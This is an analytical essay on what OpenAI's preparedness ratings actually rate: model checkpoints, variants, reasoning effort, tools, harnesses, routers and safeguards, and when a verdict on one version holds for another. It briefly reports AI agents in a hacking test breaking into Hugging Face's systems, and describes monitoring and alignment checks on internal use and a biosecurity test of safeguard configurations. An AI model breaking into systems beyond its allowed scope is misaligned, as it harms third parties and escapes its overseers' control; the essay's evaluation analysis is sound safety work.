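# What an OpenAI preparedness rating applies to: checkpoints, model variants, tools and routed systems

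## What is a preparedness rating, and why is it unclear what it rates?

OpenAI tests its most capable AI models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. It does this under a policy called the Preparedness Framework and publishes the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases. A preparedness rating is a finding in a system card about whether a model or system reaches a set level of dangerous capability in a given area. The areas are biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

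On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and covered both in one document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work. According to the system card, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. Astra also meets the High threshold in AI self-improvement, but Sol does not.

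So "GPT-6.2" has no single rating, and OpenAI had to rate its two models separately. Even that may not be specific enough, because a customer can run a model like Astra with more or less computation per answer, with or without web search, in a chat window or inside a coding agent, and behind filters that OpenAI sets differently for different users. It is therefore unclear exactly what OpenAI has rated when it writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is High in AI self-improvement.

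### The framework and its thresholds

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed on April 15, 2025. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another rewrite was on the way. The headline refers to an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks after the Axios report, OpenAI still used version 2's definitions for its Astra model.

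Version 2 covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Tracked Category is an area of capability where OpenAI sees a plausible route to severe harm and can measure a model's progress along that route. Each of the three categories has two thresholds: High, where a model significantly worsens an existing danger, and Critical, where it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

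| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training real help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, so that they can make a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to tools and equipment, completes the production of a biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
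| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as a superhuman research agent or by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model rated High, and must apply security controls while the model is still in development. The details vary by category. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour once OpenAI uses it widely in-house. For a High rating in AI self-improvement, version 2 specifically requires only the security controls. Under that wording, the rating that separates Astra from Sol adds little to what their shared ratings already required, although Mowshowitz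 notes that OpenAI stepped up its monitoring and alignment checks.

A Critical rating applies earlier, requiring safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Under version 2, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has determined what safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI had no such model in April 2025. In August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then unreleased, and on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it gave Astra the first Critical designation. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it restarted one large training run only on August 28. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after the designation, describes further measures inside the company: encrypted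 copies of the model, monitoring that can page a human to stop a job, and alignment tests that can block internal use.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Much of that evidence comes from automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card of August 6 for updated versions of two models, gives a typical example. One test has 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and its indicative threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol cleared the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High in biology, including this one, and on neither of the two tests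 that OpenAI ran for Critical. OpenAI treats the model as High, but the scores alone do not determine this, because version 2 requires a judgement based on all the evidence.

Cards from 2024 and early 2025 use an older scale. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical on a "Preparedness Scorecard", whose categories included persuasion and "model autonomy". Version 2 has no Low or Medium because, OpenAI explained, those levels played no operational part in the work. A "Medium" on an older card therefore has no direct counterpart today. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 among the releases with findings from before the change.

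### How a question reaches a model

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, "Is it too late to plant garlic?" The system that answers took many steps to build, and an evaluator could test it at almost any of them.

Training a model starts with pretraining. A neural network processes an enormous quantity of text and other data while a training program adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting what comes next. The network then contains plenty of information about garlic, but given a question about growing it, the network might well produce four more gardening questions instead of a reply. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI rewards useful answers, trains the model to decline some requests, and, for its reasoning models, uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so that the model works through a long chain of thought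 before it replies.

During training, engineers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from shortly before launch may or may not give much the same answers as the released model. Testing takes time, so evaluators often work on a nearly finished copy. The cybersecurity results in the August card, for instance, come from near-final checkpoints.

A model family usually includes several variants, which are separately trained or resized models that share a version number. GPT-5.6 launched with three: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest. OpenAI gave all three the same ratings, which is partly why the split over GPT-6.2 is interesting. The variant that answered the gardener depended partly on their subscription. According to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026), Sol was available in July 2026 only on the Plus, Pro, Business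 and Enterprise plans, while people on free plans still had an older default model in ordinary chats.

A month later, even the variant's full name was ambiguous. From August 6, a Plus subscriber who chose GPT-5.6 Sol in an ordinary chat got the August version, but the same subscriber got the July version in ChatGPT Work, a separate part of the product. OpenAI kept both versions in service and distinguished them by month in its card.

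Reasoning effort, the setting that governs how much computation a model uses before it answers, can also vary. The August update gave paying users a slider for it, and OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five settings that developers can choose from, ranging from "low" to "max". A search for a flaw in a web browser might need "max", but a question about garlic hardly would. For the August card, OpenAI ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest settings, where the vast majority of use takes place, and ran capability tests at the highest.

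The right answer also depends on the date and the local climate, so ChatGPT may search the web. Search is a tool, and the software that connects the model to it is part of the harness. The harness is everything around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. It sometimes also supplies subagents, which are further model instances that each do part of the job. The same weights in a different harness make a different product. The harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets the model run commands on a computer. When METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the Codex harness along with the model.

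Some products also use a router, a component that selects which of several models answers a request. It could send the garlic question to a small, fast model and a complicated tax problem to a large one, and the user might never find out which model replied.

Finally, there are the safeguards. They include refusal training, which is in the weights, as well as classifiers that scan conversations for dangerous content, account monitoring, and limits on who may use what. Safeguards can change how the same checkpoint responds. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a team of biosecurity evaluators, tested one checkpoint under several safeguard configurations. One task asked for help in getting past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the full production safeguards, the model refused every request. An early configuration with the biological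 classifiers off refused 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version of that configuration, which refused them all. A "railfree" version, with neither classifiers nor trained refusals for biology, refused none. This is also called a helpful-only version, meaning a test version that OpenAI has trained or adjusted so that it rarely refuses.

### The name on the rating and the thing under test

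The unit of assessment is the exact combination of weights, reasoning effort, tools, harness and safeguards that an evaluator tests. Changing any of these may change the scores, sometimes trivially and sometimes, as with the DNA task, from almost no refusals to only refusals. OpenAI's published rating for GPT-6.2 names two models but does not specify any of these components.

The threshold definitions also leave it partly unclear what a rating applies to. Most of them concern what "the model" can do, but the first route to Critical in cybersecurity concerns "a tool-augmented model", and OpenAI describes self-improvement as an ability of "an AI system". When OpenAI restated the cybersecurity threshold for Astra in September 2026, it wrote only "the model", although elsewhere on the same page it explained the designation as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". Readers have to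 work out from context whether OpenAI means the model alone or the model with tools.

A single card can also cover several products. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026. On September 22 it added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. In October OpenAI updated the two smaller models and published a separate card for them, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

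Some difference between the configuration tested and the one sold is deliberate, because a rating is meant to establish how much protection a model needs, and testing with all the protections switched on would be a poor way to find out. But the difference can be large. OpenAI noted beside the benchmark results published with its first Critical designation that they reflect Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a programme for people who do defensive security work, and "not the default production configuration". An ordinary subscriber who opened Astra that autumn was using a model rated Critical, in a configuration that OpenAI had set up specifically to keep the capabilities behind that rating out of reach.

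## What does the framework say must be rated?

OpenAI has published two versions of its framework, and neither plainly states what a rating applies to. But both have rules on what to test and when, and most of the answer can be inferred from them. In the current version, a planned release usually triggers an assessment. The rating applies to the model behind that release, equipped about as well as a capable attacker could equip it. OpenAI judges the safeguards separately for each release. Some passages don't fit this reading well, and the rules give OpenAI considerable discretion to decide that a release needs no assessment.

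### The 2023 rules: two ratings per model

Under the first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), each model got two ratings in every category, one without protective measures (pre-mitigation) and one with them (post-mitigation). OpenAI was to run the same evaluations for both, on different versions of the model. In OpenAI's made-up example scorecard, a model is rated Medium in persuasion before mitigation and Low after it.

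A High rating before mitigation meant tighter security, because someone who stole the weights could get around the mitigations. A model could be released only if its rating after mitigation was Medium or lower, and developed further only if that rating was High or lower.

OpenAI wanted the pre-mitigation rating to reflect the "worst known case". It planned to test base models with tailored prompts, as well as copies it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Neither would have mitigations in place. The tested model could therefore be one that no customer would ever use, and it could differ for each category.

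OpenAI was to repeat these tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including every time effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute usually means training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation counts as a doubling. OpenAI did not define the term in the beta or say where the doubling starts from. If it starts from the previous test, and the first test was on a checkpoint with 1 unit of effective compute, new tests fall due just past 2, 4 and 8 units. A model finished at 10 units could then launch on results from a checkpoint at just over 8 units, unless there were other signs of a change in capability.

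A rule about compute also misses changes made outside training. Connecting a finished model to a web browser, for example, adds nothing to its effective compute. The broader wording about non-trivial changes might cover this, and one of the beta's example scenarios suggests that OpenAI had such changes in mind. In that scenario, staff discover a much better prompting technique, which is enough to make them forecast that cybersecurity risk will reach Critical within six months, when a new model is due to finish training. So even in 2023 a rating depended on both the weights and the best known way of using them.

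Version 2 has only one rating, which roughly corresponds to the old pre-mitigation rating. OpenAI now calls rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and assesses the safeguards by other means. At least some of the commonly reported loosening of OpenAI's release limit is therefore a change in what the label describes. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, when it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". But the old limit applied to the post-mitigation rating, so OpenAI could already release a model rated High before mitigation if the mitigations brought it down to Medium. Under version 2, the same model stays High, and OpenAI argues separately that its safeguards are good enough.

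### What OpenAI tests under version 2

Under section 3.1 of version 2, the tests should approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract from "the deployment candidate model", the model that OpenAI is considering releasing. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available at the time (a scaffold is much the same as a harness). It also uses a helpful-only version, which may have to be a separate variant.

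Under section 3.1, OpenAI would test a model at maximum reasoning effort, in a good harness and with its refusals removed, even if it planned to sell the model at moderate effort, with no tools and with its refusals intact. This suggests that the rating describes what the weights can do when used by someone skilled and hostile. On that reading, lower effort settings and simpler products don't need their own ratings, because the rating for the strongest configuration also covers weaker ones.

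That holds only if the evaluators found the strongest configuration. OpenAI concedes that they may not have, and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the capabilities that might emerge in real use. It also says it will reassess its evaluations as techniques improve. A rating is therefore tied to a date as well as to a model, because a better scaffold may be available within months.

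OpenAI says it should also tailor the tests to the access it expects adversaries to have, for example by fine-tuning a model in testing if it plans to release the weights. In 2023 it had planned to test fine-tuned versions routinely. Under version 2, how a model is released is therefore part of what is assessed. The same weights could need a tougher assessment if OpenAI lets people download them than if it sells access to them, because anyone with the weights can train them further.

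### Which releases count

Under the general rule in section 3.2, the framework applies to a new or updated deployment if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and no existing Safeguards Report covers the corresponding risks. A Safeguards Report is the internal document in which OpenAI explains how it will control a risk. OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments.

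| Covered deployment | What has changed | Unit it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3 | There is a new model | The model |
| An agentic system that substantially extends the capability frontier, including important agents used only inside OpenAI | Model, tools and harness together can do more | The whole system |
| A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding major features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | The conditions of use, perhaps with the same weights | The deployment |
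| An incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly significant rise in capability | The weights, by a little training or by compression into another model | The individual version or variant |

Under the entries on agentic systems and changed conditions, OpenAI can owe a new assessment without having trained anything, so one rating of the weights does not necessarily cover every product built on them. But these entries, like the one on updates, apply only if a change is judged "substantial" or "significant", and OpenAI attaches no numbers to those words. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls the new structure more sensible than the old, with a clearer account of how tests and mitigations fit together, but considers the document underspecified and "totally inadequate". Its complaint that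 the framework "isn't much of a commitment" is about safeguards, for which OpenAI sets no level of assurance, but the scope rules have a similar weakness.

The condition about existing Safeguards Reports can hardly have mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI believed that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks, but it could matter a lot now. Suppose OpenAI has a sound report on its biological safeguards for one High model, and is about to release another model that is probably High too, behind the same safeguards. Read literally, the general rule doesn't cover the new model in biology, because an existing report addresses the risk. The entry for "every frontier model" suggests that the framework does cover it. OpenAI has taken this wider view for its main releases. It gave both GPT-6.2 models a biology rating, although it already treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in that category.

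OpenAI can also assess a model before a version is ready for release. If forecasts suggest that a model might pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI will choose a suitable checkpoint and apply the framework to it. Astra is a clear example. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI based its warning on results from "the past few days", nearly four weeks before the model launched.

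### Footnote 6

Footnote 6, in the entry on updates and distilled models, is the closest thing in version 2 to a rule for applying a finding about one model to another. It covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing an existing one. Distilling means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a larger one. Fine-tuning means training a model further on selected data, and quantizing means storing its weights as less precise numbers so that it takes less computing power to run. If OpenAI has determined that the original model does not cross a High threshold, the derived model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that the derived model's capability has increased significantly.

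Inferring that a child model is below High because its parent is relies on a transfer premise, an assumption that lets a rating of one model or system apply to another. Here the premise is that the child is no more capable than its parent in the category being rated. If that is true and the parent is below the High threshold, the child is below it too.

The inference in footnote 6 works in one direction only. If a parent model is High, a smaller version that is no more capable could be High or below it. A low score for the smaller version doesn't show whether the parent is High either. In AI self-improvement, GPT-6.2 Astra is High and GPT-6.2 Sol is not. These ratings are compatible with the footnote, but whatever the relation between the two models, OpenAI could not have derived Sol's result from the footnote and needed evidence about Sol itself.

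When OpenAI wrote the footnote, it could apply to descendants of every model the company had, but it covers far less today. GPT-6.2 Astra is at or above High in all three Tracked Categories, so none of its descendants qualify. GPT-6.2 Sol is below High only in self-improvement, and whether its descendants qualify there depends on what OpenAI means by a parent that does not cross "a High capability threshold". The phrase could refer to the threshold in the category at issue or to any High threshold.

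The premise can fail even for a parent below High. The purpose of fine-tuning is to make a model better at something, and in 2023 OpenAI gave this as its reason for testing fine-tuned versions. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, since OpenAI is supposed to have pushed the parent hard in testing. But testing a general-purpose parent may reveal little about a child that OpenAI has trained specifically to find software flaws. A distilled model might also overtake its parent if it then gets more reinforcement learning. OpenAI observes in version 2 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that a little extra training has little effect. Quantizing looks safest, because it normally adds no skill.

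The parent's rating could also be wrong, since it comes from tests that OpenAI regards as a lower bound on capability. Small increases can add up too, even when no update looks like a significant jump from the one before. For example, if High began at 100 and the parent stood at 90, three successive updates that each added 4% would bring the latest model to about 101.

The exception for significant increases should catch such cases, but OpenAI needs a reason to suspect an increase, and the best evidence would come from the test that the footnote may allow it to skip. General benchmarks and user reports can provide some evidence instead. The footnote also mentions "safety measures" but not tests, so OpenAI could test every derived model and use the footnote only to avoid designing new safeguards. The footnote would then be much less risky. How well the premise holds for OpenAI's actual variants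 is an empirical question.

### GPT-4.1

The first dispute over scope began on April 14, 2025, the day before OpenAI published version 2 of the framework, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI promoted the model to developers, partly for its coding, but said it was not a frontier model and so had no system card. Critics objected that OpenAI had released a major new model without a safety report.

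OpenAI's explanation fits version 2 better than the beta, which was still in force that day. The beta requires testing based on changes in capability and effective compute, and it does not exempt models below the frontier. But OpenAI had not promised in the beta to publish a card for each model. Under the beta, the complaint would strictly have to be that OpenAI skipped the tests, which the missing card does not establish.

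Under version 2, whether a model must be rated depends largely on the word "frontier", which OpenAI illustrates with o1 and o3 but does not define. If it means OpenAI's most capable models, GPT-4.1 is not covered as long as others are clearly more capable. OpenAI could then argue that because its strongest models had not reached High, a weaker one had no plausible chance of doing so. This argument is reasonable, and it reduces the work for a company that said in version 2 that it was releasing models more often than ever.

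But the argument holds only if GPT-4.1 is weaker in each Tracked Category, and a general ranking does not establish that. A model can be behind at mathematics but ahead at some kinds of programming, in which case its overall standing is poor evidence about its cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's practice was also inconsistent with a narrow reading, since it had published findings for o3-mini, a deliberately small model, a few months earlier.

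In version 2, OpenAI commits to publishing results for "major deployments", which may be fewer than the deployments the framework covers. GPT-4.1 might have gone through the full tests without any public notice, or OpenAI might have inferred its status from stronger models or decided that the framework did not apply. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to say which. The critics have the stronger argument here, because even if GPT-4.1 was well below High, a paragraph explaining why would have let outsiders check the inference. The same problem arises for anything OpenAI later derived from GPT-4.1, because footnote 6 requires a determination about the parent model.

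### Model, system or deployment

The terms used in version 2 do not make clear what a rating applies to. OpenAI uses "model", "AI system", "covered system", "covered model" and "deployment", often within a page or two, and never defines "covered system". Its evaluations are meant to show whether a covered system has reached a threshold, but most thresholds describe a model, and meeting an indicative threshold signals that a deployment may have reached one.

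Some of the differences in wording between the categories are probably loose drafting, but they affect what must be rated. In biology, High concerns help for a novice, which fits a model answering questions, but one route to Critical concerns a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment". Because the text says "can be", a model would qualify even if OpenAI never sold it with laboratory equipment attached, so this passage supports counting tools that somebody could add as well as those in the product.

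Cybersecurity is less clear. The first route to Critical requires a "tool-augmented model", while the High threshold mentions only "the model". This difference seems to be left over from the beta, so it probably doesn't mean that tools are excluded from High. The beta used "tool-augmented" in both definitions, but OpenAI then completely rewrote the High definition and kept most of the Critical one. Section 3.1 also includes the best available scaffolds in the tests for every category. If that is right, it makes little difference that OpenAI left out "tool-augmented" when it restated the Critical threshold for Astra on August 7 and again in September.

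AI self-improvement is the hardest category to apply to a model on its own. The High threshold is about a model's impact on OpenAI's researchers, which also depends on the company's internal tools, how many copies of the model it runs and what it lets those copies access. One of the two signs of Critical is a sustained speed-up in producing new models. An evaluator couldn't determine that from the weights alone and would have to look at the pace of OpenAI's research. These passages support rating the model together with the organisation using it.

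The framework ties safeguards to the deployment much more clearly. A Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could arise in "the given deployment", and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend different conditions of release, such as limiting access to trusted customers, without changing the model's capability rating. Deployment includes use inside the company. In the Astra card, OpenAI reads the framework as requiring safeguards for internal deployment because of the model's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously.

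Most of the text therefore fits a mixed reading, in which a deployment, or sometimes a forecast, triggers the assessment, the rating describes the model with the best tools and settings the relevant adversary could use, and the safeguards are specific to the deployment. This reading explains how OpenAI could call Astra Critical "with the right tools and access" and still sell most people a version without that access. It does not explain the self-improvement category very well, and it leaves open what OpenAI has rated when it assesses an agentic system in its own right.

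### The update that OpenAI expected

As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published a successor to version 2 that might clear some of this up. In version 2, it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, and that it would review the text at least once a year.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address new legal requirements, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework. But the announcement of Astra's Critical rating two weeks later still links the words "Preparedness Framework" to OpenAI's April 2025 post. So OpenAI's first Critical model arrived under the April 2025 text, which the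 company had expected to update first. That expectation was not a promise, but its purpose was presumably to have rules for Critical models ready before there was one.

OpenAI's publications since August suggest that the next version of the framework may use different units. Its new monitoring rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all use with tools. The rule applies based on a model's capability and the kind of work it is doing, whether or not a product has been released. OpenAI also wants the revised framework to reflect the environments in which models operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.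 OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. Under such a rule, it would have to assess a training run before the model it might eventually rate exists in its final form.

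## When does a verdict on one version hold for another?

OpenAI can't test every combination of checkpoint, effort setting, tools and filters that people will run, so it has to apply some verdicts to untested combinations. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the untested combination compares with the tested one, and on whether the verdict was "below the threshold" or "at or above it".

Some notation makes the assumptions easier to see. Write a unit of assessment as

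u = (weights, reasoning effort, tools and harness, safeguards).

C(u) is the capability of unit u in one Tracked Category, meaning the most that a skilled and hostile user could get out of it. T is the capability threshold on the same scale. The tested unit is u₀ and the untested one is u₁. For a capability rating, evaluators test with as few safeguards as they can, usually by using a helpful-only version. OpenAI defines High and Critical in words, so there are no numbers to look up for C or T, but an argument about versions has the same structure without them.

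### "Below" and "at or above"

Suppose evaluators correctly find that u₀ is below the threshold. For u₁ to be below it too, any gain has to be smaller than the margin:

C(u₁) − C(u₀) < T − C(u₀).

OpenAI could argue that u₁ is no more capable than u₀. The left side is then zero or negative, so the size of the margin doesn't matter and a ranking of the two units is enough. Or it could accept that u₁ may be more capable and argue that the gain is within the margin, which requires estimates of both the gain and the margin.

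A verdict of "at or above" also holds for any unit at least as capable as u₀. A developer can apply it to a weaker unit without proof, and at worst this adds needless safeguards: refusals for honest biology students, delays for security researchers, and the cost of monitoring. Wrongly applying "below" to a stronger unit could put a dangerous model on sale without the safeguards it needs.

Showing that a model lacks a capability is also harder than showing that it has one. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI, points out that developers can prove a capability by demonstrating it, whereas a failed test leaves open whether better prompting or fine-tuning would have succeeded. A score is a lower bound on C(u₀), so the margin that evaluators calculate from it may be too large. For example, if a model scores 45 on a test with a threshold of 54, the margin appears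 to be 9 points, but if a better prompt would have added 5 points, the margin is only 4.

### The side-claim in every transfer

Safety engineers have a standard format for such arguments called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for cyberattack risk. It rests on an inability argument, the claim that a model can't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards.

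The sketch relies on substitution, one of several standard argument steps that Goemans and colleagues took from Bloomfield and Netkachova's *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (2014). Substitution turns a claim about one object into a claim about a similar object. For example, to show that a system is bad at finding software flaws, a developer shows that it fails a set of flaw-finding exercises. The developer must then defend the side-claim that the exercises and test conditions represent the real world.

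Applying the result to another version of the model is a further substitution. It depends on the transfer premise, the side-claim that the result also holds for that version. Good evidence for the exercises doesn't support this premise, because even excellent exercises may have been run on a different version. *Safety Cases* treats this problem separately within inability arguments, which require developers to show that a system will remain incapable even as it learns or as people modify it after release.

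Whether a verdict on one version holds for another is a question of external validity, the measurement literature's term for whether a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. What counts as "outside" depends on what is being evaluated. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a test that caps how much text an agent may generate. A cap that cuts the agent's work short makes the measurement wrong if evaluators want to know what the model can do. If they want to know what the model can do in that harness and under that cap, the measurement is right, but it may not hold for a customer who lets the agent generate more text.

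Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes comparing two settings on five points: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. He warns that product names and version families do not establish that the object tested is the same. When OpenAI or anyone else applies one unit's capability verdict to another, the argument usually relies on one or more of four premises.

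| Premise | Assumption | Evidence needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sameness | The base model is unchanged, so C(u₁) = C(u₀) | Proof that the weights are identical, and a reason to think no other change matters | Further training, or a better harness around the same weights |
| Dominance | C(u₁) ≤ C(u₀) | A comparison in the category at issue, with serious effort to get the best out of both units | The supposedly weaker unit is specialised |
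| Small change | The gain is smaller than the margin | An upper bound on the gain and a lower bound on the margin | Gains add up, or the test is too noisy to detect them |
| Proxy | Known scores of one unit predict the unknown capability of another | A relation that holds across many other units, with errors smaller than the margin | The new unit is an exception |

### Sameness

Two models built on the same base model can differ a lot, because training after pretraining can change a model substantially with little computation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a review of 16 ways to enhance a model after pretraining. They generally took less than 1% of the computation used for pretraining, and they improved capabilities about as much as five times more pretraining would have.

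The change can also differ from skill to skill. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares checkpoints of a small security model from before and after reinforcement learning. The later checkpoint scored 9.7 points higher on a test of cyber threat intelligence and 2.4 points lower on a test of security knowledge. An evaluator who ran only the knowledge test would have concluded that the model had got slightly worse.

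Identical weights don't guarantee that a verdict still holds if the harness improves. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, with its weights unchanged, in harnesses that AI models had written for it. On one platform, harnesses written by stronger models raised its score by 0.31, compared with 0.17 for harnesses it wrote for itself.

A developer can confirm that two files of weights match, but outsiders generally can't. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and none of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the safety document. A single name can also cover many versions. DeepSeek served ten documented releases as "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. Verification is technically feasible, since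 the hosting company Replicate labels each model with a code calculated from its contents, which changes if the model does.

### Dominance

Dominance is most convincing when u₁ is a restricted form of u₀, with the same weights but less computation or fewer tools, because anyone with the full version could leave the extras unused. But the highest setting isn't always the strongest. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate. On the factual questions in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, with almost no change in accuracy. Evaluators can account for this by testing several settings and taking the best score.

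When two models have different weights, size is weak evidence of which is more capable. In *SecJev* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters that had trained on security decisions beat a related, unspecialised model with 9 billion by 20.5 points in average accuracy. Those tasks mostly involve classifying and judging, which is very different from breaking into a hardened network, but the result shows that specialisation can outweigh an elevenfold difference in size. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best performance developers reached after post-training rose steadily with the computation used to train the base model, although larger base models sometimes scored below smaller ones. Computation is therefore a fair guide to what a developer could eventually get out of a model, but a much worse guide to which of two particular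 models is more capable.

Whether a test result from one good harness holds for others is more disputed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. They cite a software benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when the harness changed, while six leading models in a common harness were only 4.9 points apart. If they are right, a score describes a model and harness together, and a rating of "the model" means very little unless the harness is specified.

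Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that earlier studies mostly ran each model-harness pair once, so nobody could tell a harness effect from ordinary variation between runs. They ran seven models in three established coding harnesses and repeated many runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of about 13% of the tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed about as many. On a larger set, eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model showed a difference within 5 points. But OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another.

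Liu and Han have the better evidence on harnesses that already work well. Poor harnesses seem to cause much larger gaps. Liu and Han mention an earlier study in which a harness scored 19.1% when minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected. An evaluator who uses a mature, properly connected harness therefore probably gets close to the best score for most models. But the exceptions depend on the model, so the harness that suited the last model may not suit the next. All of this evidence comes from coding and data work, not from attacks on defended systems.

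### Small change

Suppose a model scores 45 on a test with a threshold of 54. Its developer then releases three updates, each adding 4 points to the score. For simplicity, suppose the scores measure capability perfectly.

| Update | Score before | Margin before | Gain | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 9 | 4 | 49 |
| 2 | 49 | 5 | 4 | 53 |
| 3 | 53 | 1 | 4 | 57 |

If the developer retests only after a jump of 5 points or more, it never retests, and the third update takes the model over the threshold. Comparing each gain with the original margin of 9 fails too. The developer has to add up the gains since the last full test, which come to 4, 8 and then 12.

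In practice the developer won't know that each update adds exactly 4 points. If it knows only that an update adds at most 5, it can justify one update without a full test but not two, because two might add 10.

Small gains are also hard to detect. By Liu and Han's calculation, evaluators using 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five, so they could easily miss a 4-point gain from an update. With 45 tasks, they would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time, so they could mistake the entire rise in score from 45 to 57 for noise.

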